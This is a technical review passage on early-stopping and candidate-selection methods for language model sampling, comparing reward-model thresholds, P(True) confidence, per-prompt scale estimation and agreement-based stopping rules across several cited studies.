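The value of combining two scorers depends on how often they fail on the same questions. Suppose a reward model and the model's own confidence each pick a wrong candidate on 30% of questions. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 9% of questions, and a good way of combining them could correct many of the mistakes that only one of them makes. If they always fail on the same questions, choosing between their picks gains nothing. Developers can measure the overlap on a few hundred marked questions that each have at least one right candidate.

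Combining several confidence scores from one model offers less variety. Ding compared such scores from GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement alone had a rank correlation of 0.31 with whether the majority answer was right, and combining it with P(True) and stated confidence gave 0.30, but the combination reduced calibration error from 0.30 to 0.13. The correlations are imprecise with so few questions, and they compare scores across questions, not across candidate answers to the same question.

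A confidence filter can delay a reward model's decline in large pools, but it doesn't remove the cause. In the normal example, 450 right and 450 wrong candidates have equal average top scores of about 4.5. If a filter keeps 60% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, regardless of their reward scores, the average top scores fall to about 4.3 for right candidates and 4.1 for wrong ones. The wrong candidates' scores still have the wider spread, so their top score catches up if the pool keeps growing. This may partly explain why the filter Giannone and colleagues tested added only a little to a reward-weighted vote.

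When answers can be matched, voting by reward rank limits the influence of any single extreme score, and confidence can then adjust the weights. For programs and agent tasks, the system has to pick one candidate, so limiting the pool size matters more. Keeping only the most confident candidates is risky on those tasks because it may discard the right ones. The results on hard problems support using where the uncertainty occurs instead, though neither Zhao and colleagues nor Kong and colleagues show that this improves selection when a good reward model is already available.

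## Trials of stopping early when a score is high enough

A system can also sample fewer answers by drawing one at a time and stopping when an answer's score reaches a threshold. Easy questions then take only one or two draws, which leaves more computation for hard ones. If a fraction p of the model's answers to a question reach the threshold, the system needs 1/p draws on average.

Stopping early at a threshold depends more heavily on the score's scale than any other use of a score does. Suppose a reward model's scores for two prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 2 for the first prompt and −2 for the second, only because Bradley–Terry scores include an arbitrary constant that can differ between prompts. At a threshold of 1.5, 69% of answers to the first prompt pass, so the system stops after 1.4 draws on average. Only 0.02% of answers to the second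 prompt pass, so it needs about 4,300 draws.

A calibrated probability avoids this problem, but a threshold of 0.9 still doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, 90% of answers reach the threshold and 98% of those are right. On hard questions, 10% reach it and 40% of those are right. With one draw per question, 92% of the answers that reach the threshold are right. But the system keeps drawing until every question has an accepted answer, so half of the answers it returns are to hard questions, and only 69% of all returned answers are right.

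### Stopping on P(True)

Huang and colleagues tested early stopping with P(True), both before and after their Self-Calibration training. With cᵢ as the confidence in response i and τ as the threshold, the rule is

return response i if cᵢ ≥ τ, otherwise draw response i + 1

They set τ so that the average number of responses per question came close to a target. The experiment therefore compares rules at about the same average number of responses, but it doesn't test whether one threshold works everywhere. The table gives accuracy at an average of 16 responses. All the rules used responses from the trained models, and "untrained" means that P(True) came from the original model.

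| Model | Test | Best-of-16 | Early stopping, untrained | Early stopping, trained | Majority vote | Vote weighted by trained P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Object Counting | 69.2% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 76.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MathQA | 81.0% | 83.4% | 83.6% | 81.0% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 86.4% | 87.3% | 87.7% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Object Counting | 76.8% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
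| Qwen2.5-7B | MathQA | 86.8% | 87.5% | 87.8% | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 90.2% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Object Counting | 54.0% | 64.8% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | MathQA | 90.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | ARC-Challenge | 58.9% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 65.6% | 66.5% |

Early stopping with trained confidence beat Best-of-N in all nine tests, by 4.8 points on average. Accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.6% for Llama on MathQA and from 58.9% to 66.5% for DeepSeek on ARC-Challenge. Training the confidence score contributed little to most of these gains, since untrained P(True) came within 0.6 points of trained P(True) in eight of the nine tests. The exception was DeepSeek on Object Counting, where untrained P(True) was 6 points behind. A plain majority vote came within 0.7 points of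 early stopping on average.

The gains may not come from stopping early. In eight of the nine tests, early stopping had exactly the same accuracy as the weighted vote, although a rule that returns a single response should sometimes disagree with a vote. The most likely explanation is that the system used the vote when no response reached the threshold, and that this happened on most questions. If 16 was also the maximum number of responses, an average of 16 would mean that sampling never stopped early.

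The results at an average of four responses are a better test because the two rules performed differently there. Early stopping with trained confidence beat Best-of-N in five tests, tied in two and lost in two, with an average lead of 0.4 points. With untrained confidence, it trailed Best-of-N by 0.3 points. Huang and colleagues write that Best-of-N does better when few responses are sampled because a low threshold can end sampling before a better response appears, but these results only partly support their claim. A plain majority vote among four responses beat early stopping with trained confidence by 1.4 points on average.

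### Learning the reward scale of each prompt

In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025), Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi reject a fixed reward threshold for stopping. When they scored 960 responses to each of 100 prompts with the same reward model, the median score varied widely from prompt to prompt. Their method instead estimates each prompt's score scale while it samples.

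It builds on a puzzle called Pandora's box. A player pays a cost c to open each box and can keep the best prize found so far. For a player who knows how the prizes are distributed, Weitzman's rule from the 1970s is optimal. The player should stop at the first prize worth at least τ, where

E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

and v is the value of the next prize. The left side is the expected gain from opening one more box while holding a prize worth τ. If prizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each box costs 0.005, the equation becomes (1 − τ)²/2 = 0.005, so τ is 0.9 and the player opens ten boxes on average.

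The same example shows how many draws early stopping could save if each prompt's scale were known. If each prize is an answer's quantile, the accepted answer averages 0.95, and Best-of-N needs 19 candidates to reach that average. In general, stopping early with a known scale takes (N + 1)/2 draws to match the average quantile of Best-of-N, which saves nearly half the draws when N is large.

Kalayci and colleagues measure each reward v against κ, the reward that only 1% of the model's responses to that prompt exceed. They call the result the acceptance rate:

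acceptance rate = min(1, 2e^v / (e^v + e^κ))

A response that scores κ or more has a rate of 1. The rate is 0.90 for a score 0.2 below κ and 0.24 for a score 2 below. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt shifts v and κ equally, so the rate stays the same, but multiplying the scores by a constant changes it.

The system doesn't know κ in advance, so the method works as follows:

1. Draw and score a minimum number of responses.
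2. Take the exponential of each reward, and fit an exponential distribution to the values above the median.
3. Use this fit to estimate κ and the chance that another draw would do better. Allow for the uncertainty of a small sample in a way that favours more sampling.
4. Calculate Weitzman's threshold for the acceptance rate, given the cost of a draw.
5. Stop if the best response so far reaches that threshold. Otherwise draw another and repeat from step 2.

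A simpler version stops when the best response reaches a chosen acceptance rate, such as 0.9. In both versions, the stopping calculation takes less than a hundredth of a second on one processor core.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, again with 960 responses for each combination. They shuffled the responses 100 times to average out the effect of their order. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 or more, the method used 15% to 35% fewer responses than a fixed N that reached the same average rate. The savings grew as the target rose. When both approaches used the same average number of responses, the method found the higher reward more than 54% of the time at most cost settings, counting ties as half a win.

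These savings are smaller than the nearly one-half that would be possible if the scale were known. Part of the difference probably comes from having to learn the scale, although the two calculations measure quality differently. For a simplified version of the method, Kalayci and colleagues prove that if scores follow an exponential distribution with an unknown mean, the expected loss compared with Weitzman's rule is at most about one mean score, up to logarithmic factors, as long as the method's confidence bounds hold. If the mean is 1 and each draw subtracts 0.01, the average result under Weitzman's rule is 4.6 after those deductions, so a loss of 1 would be noticeable.

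The experiments measured reward rather than correctness, so they cannot show whether the accepted answers were right. Like other scores rescaled within a prompt, the acceptance rate does not show when all the answers to that prompt are bad.

A threshold that adapts to each prompt can still depend on the arbitrary constant. Suppose a system accepts any candidate that scores at least 1.5 times the median for its prompt. The table shows how adding or subtracting 3 changes the result for three candidates.

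| Change | Scores | Median | Threshold | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Add 3 | 4, 5, 7 | 5 | 7.5 | none |
| Subtract 3 | −2, −1, 1 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 and 1 |

In the last row, the threshold is below the median, so an ordinary candidate passes. A threshold of the median plus 1.5 would accept only the top candidate in each of the three rows, because it rises and falls with the scores.

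### A reward model that can reject every answer

Developers can instead fix the zero when they train the reward model. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let the person comparing answers reject all of them. If the answers to prompt x have rewards R(x, y₁), R(x, y₂) and so on, the probability of choosing answer i is

P(choose yᵢ) = exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(R(x, yⱼ)))

The 1 in the denominator stands for the option to reject every answer, which has a reward of zero. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the chance that a person rejects both is 1/(1 + e¹ + e⁰), or 21%. Adding 2 to both rewards lowers it to 3.5%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first answer beats the second 73% of the time in both cases, so the data could not distinguish the original rewards from the raised ones. Including the reject option makes them distinguishable, and a positive reward then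 means that people are more likely to choose the answer than to reject it.

Letting people reject both answers adds a choice to each comparison but requires no extra comparisons. One public data set, HelpSteer2-Preference, already had a label for cases where neither response was valid, but its makers removed those examples before training. Developers also have to keep rejections as common in the training data as they were in the original comparisons. If people reject both answers in 40% of comparisons and a developer discards rejections until they make up 20% of the data, every reward rises by log(0.8/0.6) − log(0.2/0.4) = 0.98. A threshold of zero would then accept answers that people usually reject.

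Rho and Lee use this reward model to decide whether to draw more candidates. In the main experiment, the system draws 16 responses and stops if the best one scores above a threshold. If not, it draws another 16 and checks again. The fast version keeps the threshold at zero. The strict version raises it as the pool grows, because the highest of many noisy scores is more likely to be above zero by chance. Its threshold τ_N for a pool of N solves

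F(τ_N)^N = F(0)

where F(r) is the share of responses to hard prompts that score r or less. If 98% of those responses score below zero, the threshold for 16 candidates must be high enough that 99.87% score below it. To find hard prompts, Rho and Lee drew 150 responses to each of 500 prompts and looked for prompts where the reward model accepted very few. This took 75,000 responses but no further labels.

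The table compares both versions with ordinary Best-of-32, which accepts its winner if the score is above zero. (The paper reports 1,000 test prompts, but each row of its full results adds up to 2,000.)

| Rule | Threshold | Good responses accepted | Good responses rejected | Bad responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 0 | 1,539 | 74 | 210 |
| Fast version | 0 | 1,510 | 73 | 225 |
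| Strict version | 0.599, then 0.748 | 1,053 | 548 | 63 |

The fast version cut the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, or about 23%, and accepted slightly more bad responses. The strict version accepted 70% fewer bad responses but also rejected a third of the good ones. Most of that change probably comes from the higher threshold rather than from stopping early, since Best-of-32 with the same threshold would also have rejected more responses.

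In this small, artificial experiment, a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters wrote film reviews of up to 196 tokens. A sentiment classifier replaced human judges, so a response counted as "good" if its sentiment was positive. Human judges may disagree about what is acceptable, and their standards may vary between prompts in ways that are harder to learn.

### Whether one threshold suits several reward models

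An older study, *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), suggests that reward thresholds can be fairly stable. Its method accepts or rejects text in short segments. The model writes until its next-token entropy is high, which often marks the start of a new idea, and a reward model then scores the text so far. If the score r is at least the current threshold τ, the system keeps the segment. Otherwise it keeps the segment with probability exp((r − τ)/β). With β = 0.7, the paper's setting, a segment that scores 0.5 below the threshold has a 49% chance of being kept. The threshold rises towards a final target as the response gets longer.

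Li and colleagues compared the scores of two reward models on the same collection of conversations. The averages were close but the spreads differed, and they concluded that suitable thresholds are relatively consistent across reward models. Their final target scores were also similar, at 8.5 for one pairing of language model and reward model and 9.0 for the other.

Similar averages only weakly support this conclusion, because a stopping rule depends on the high end of the distribution. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, about one response in 4,300 reaches 8.5. With a standard deviation of 3.5, about one in six does.

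Other results in the same paper also count against a shared threshold. Ordinary answers from the same LLaMA model averaged 5.80 under one reward model and 1.58 under the other. In a version that accepts or rejects whole responses, the LLaMA pairing needed 19.95 responses on average, almost as many as Best-of-20, while the Mistral pairing needed 15.38. Li and colleagues found their goals by searching over several values, and raising the goal from 8.0 to 9.0 for the LLaMA pairing increased the number of model calls by 50%. The two tuned thresholds happened to be close, but this does not show that a developer could transfer one without tuning.

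### Whether confidence thresholds transfer

A threshold that works for one model may not work for another, even though probabilities have the same range for every model. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the untrained Qwen model was very underconfident on GSM8K. Nearly nine in ten of its responses were right, but its average P(True) was at most 0.23, so a threshold of 0.9 would have rejected at least 74% of all its responses. Llama was right less often, but its average P(True) was at least 0.63, so the same threshold could have rejected a much smaller share of its responses.

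Self-Calibration reduces such differences but doesn't remove them. After training, the DeepSeek model had a calibration error of 0.046 on Object Counting and 0.400 on GSM8K, even though the training data included GSM8K questions. Qwen's error ranged from 0.056 on ARC-Easy to 0.245 on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. The same threshold can therefore correspond to very different accuracies on different data sets.

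The wording of the confidence question can also affect accuracy. Huang and colleagues tried six alternatives to "Is the answer correct?" with the trained Llama model and an average of four responses. Early-stopping accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 81.9% on MathQA and from 86.2% to 86.8% on ARC-Challenge. On Object Counting it ranged from 67.2% to 73.6%, and the wording used in training gave the lowest result.

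Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested transfer more directly in *Thought calibration*. Their method decides when to end a single chain of thought, rather than when to stop drawing candidates. They trained small linear classifiers on a reasoning model's hidden states to predict, for example, whether the model's current answer would match its answer after using its full token budget. They used held-out questions to choose a threshold that keeps the risk of a wrong decision below a set level. This guarantee applies only to new questions that resemble the held-out ones.

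On such questions, Wu and colleagues cut the number of reasoning tokens by up to 60% without lowering accuracy. On three other collections, AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, the largest reduction was 20%. In the worst case, the method was only as efficient as giving every question the same token limit. The 60% figure comes from tests of three models and the 20% figure from one, so they are not fully comparable, but the method clearly lost much of its benefit on unfamiliar questions. Each model had its own classifiers, so the experiment did not test a threshold from one model on another.

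Thresholds on a model's own signals can partly carry over to new data sets, but developers still have to check them on each one. A new model needs its own threshold.

### What stopping costs without a universal threshold

Huang and colleagues are right that a raw Bradley–Terry score cannot support one threshold for every prompt, but the methods above address this with a moderate amount of extra work. Learning the scale during sampling requires no labels and still reduces the number of responses generated by 15% to 35%. However, it needs several responses before the first decision, so it cannot help a system that can generate only two or three. Training with a reject option removes that requirement, but developers have to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. Reward models trained on right/wrong labels need neither method, because their scores already have a fixed zero.

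Whether a score comes from a reward model or from the generator, developers need some marked answers to estimate how accurate the accepted answers are at a given threshold on a new data set. If 90% of accepted answers are right, marking 100 of them gives an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and marking 900 reduces it to 1 point. Developers should mark the answers that the system returns after stopping, because accuracy among all high-scoring answers can be much higher, as the opening example showed.

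When software can match final answers, a system can stop on agreement and avoid score scales altogether. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, describe a rule that uses only the counts of the two most common answers, s₁ and s₂. It stops when

∫ from ½ to 1 of q^s₁ (1 − q)^s₂ dq / ∫ from 0 to 1 of q^s₁ (1 − q)^s₂ dq ≥ γ

The left side estimates the probability that the leading answer in the sample is the model's most common answer overall. With γ = 0.95, the system stops after four identical answers, or after six matching answers and one different one. A given γ means the same thing on every prompt, but it applies to whether the answer is the model's most common one, not whether it is right. Qiu and colleagues note that stopping on reward, by contrast, typically depends on the reward being correct and on assumptions about how rewards are distributed.

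Huang and colleagues found that, at a target average of four responses, stopping on agreement was 1.9 points more accurate than stopping on trained P(True), averaged over the nine tests. Weighting the agreement by trained P(True) added another 0.7 points. Some of this lead may come from extra samples, because Llama's results with the agreement rule were almost the same at targets of four and 16. A threshold on a score would be most useful for essays and most programs, where agreement cannot help, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested confidence thresholds on those tasks.
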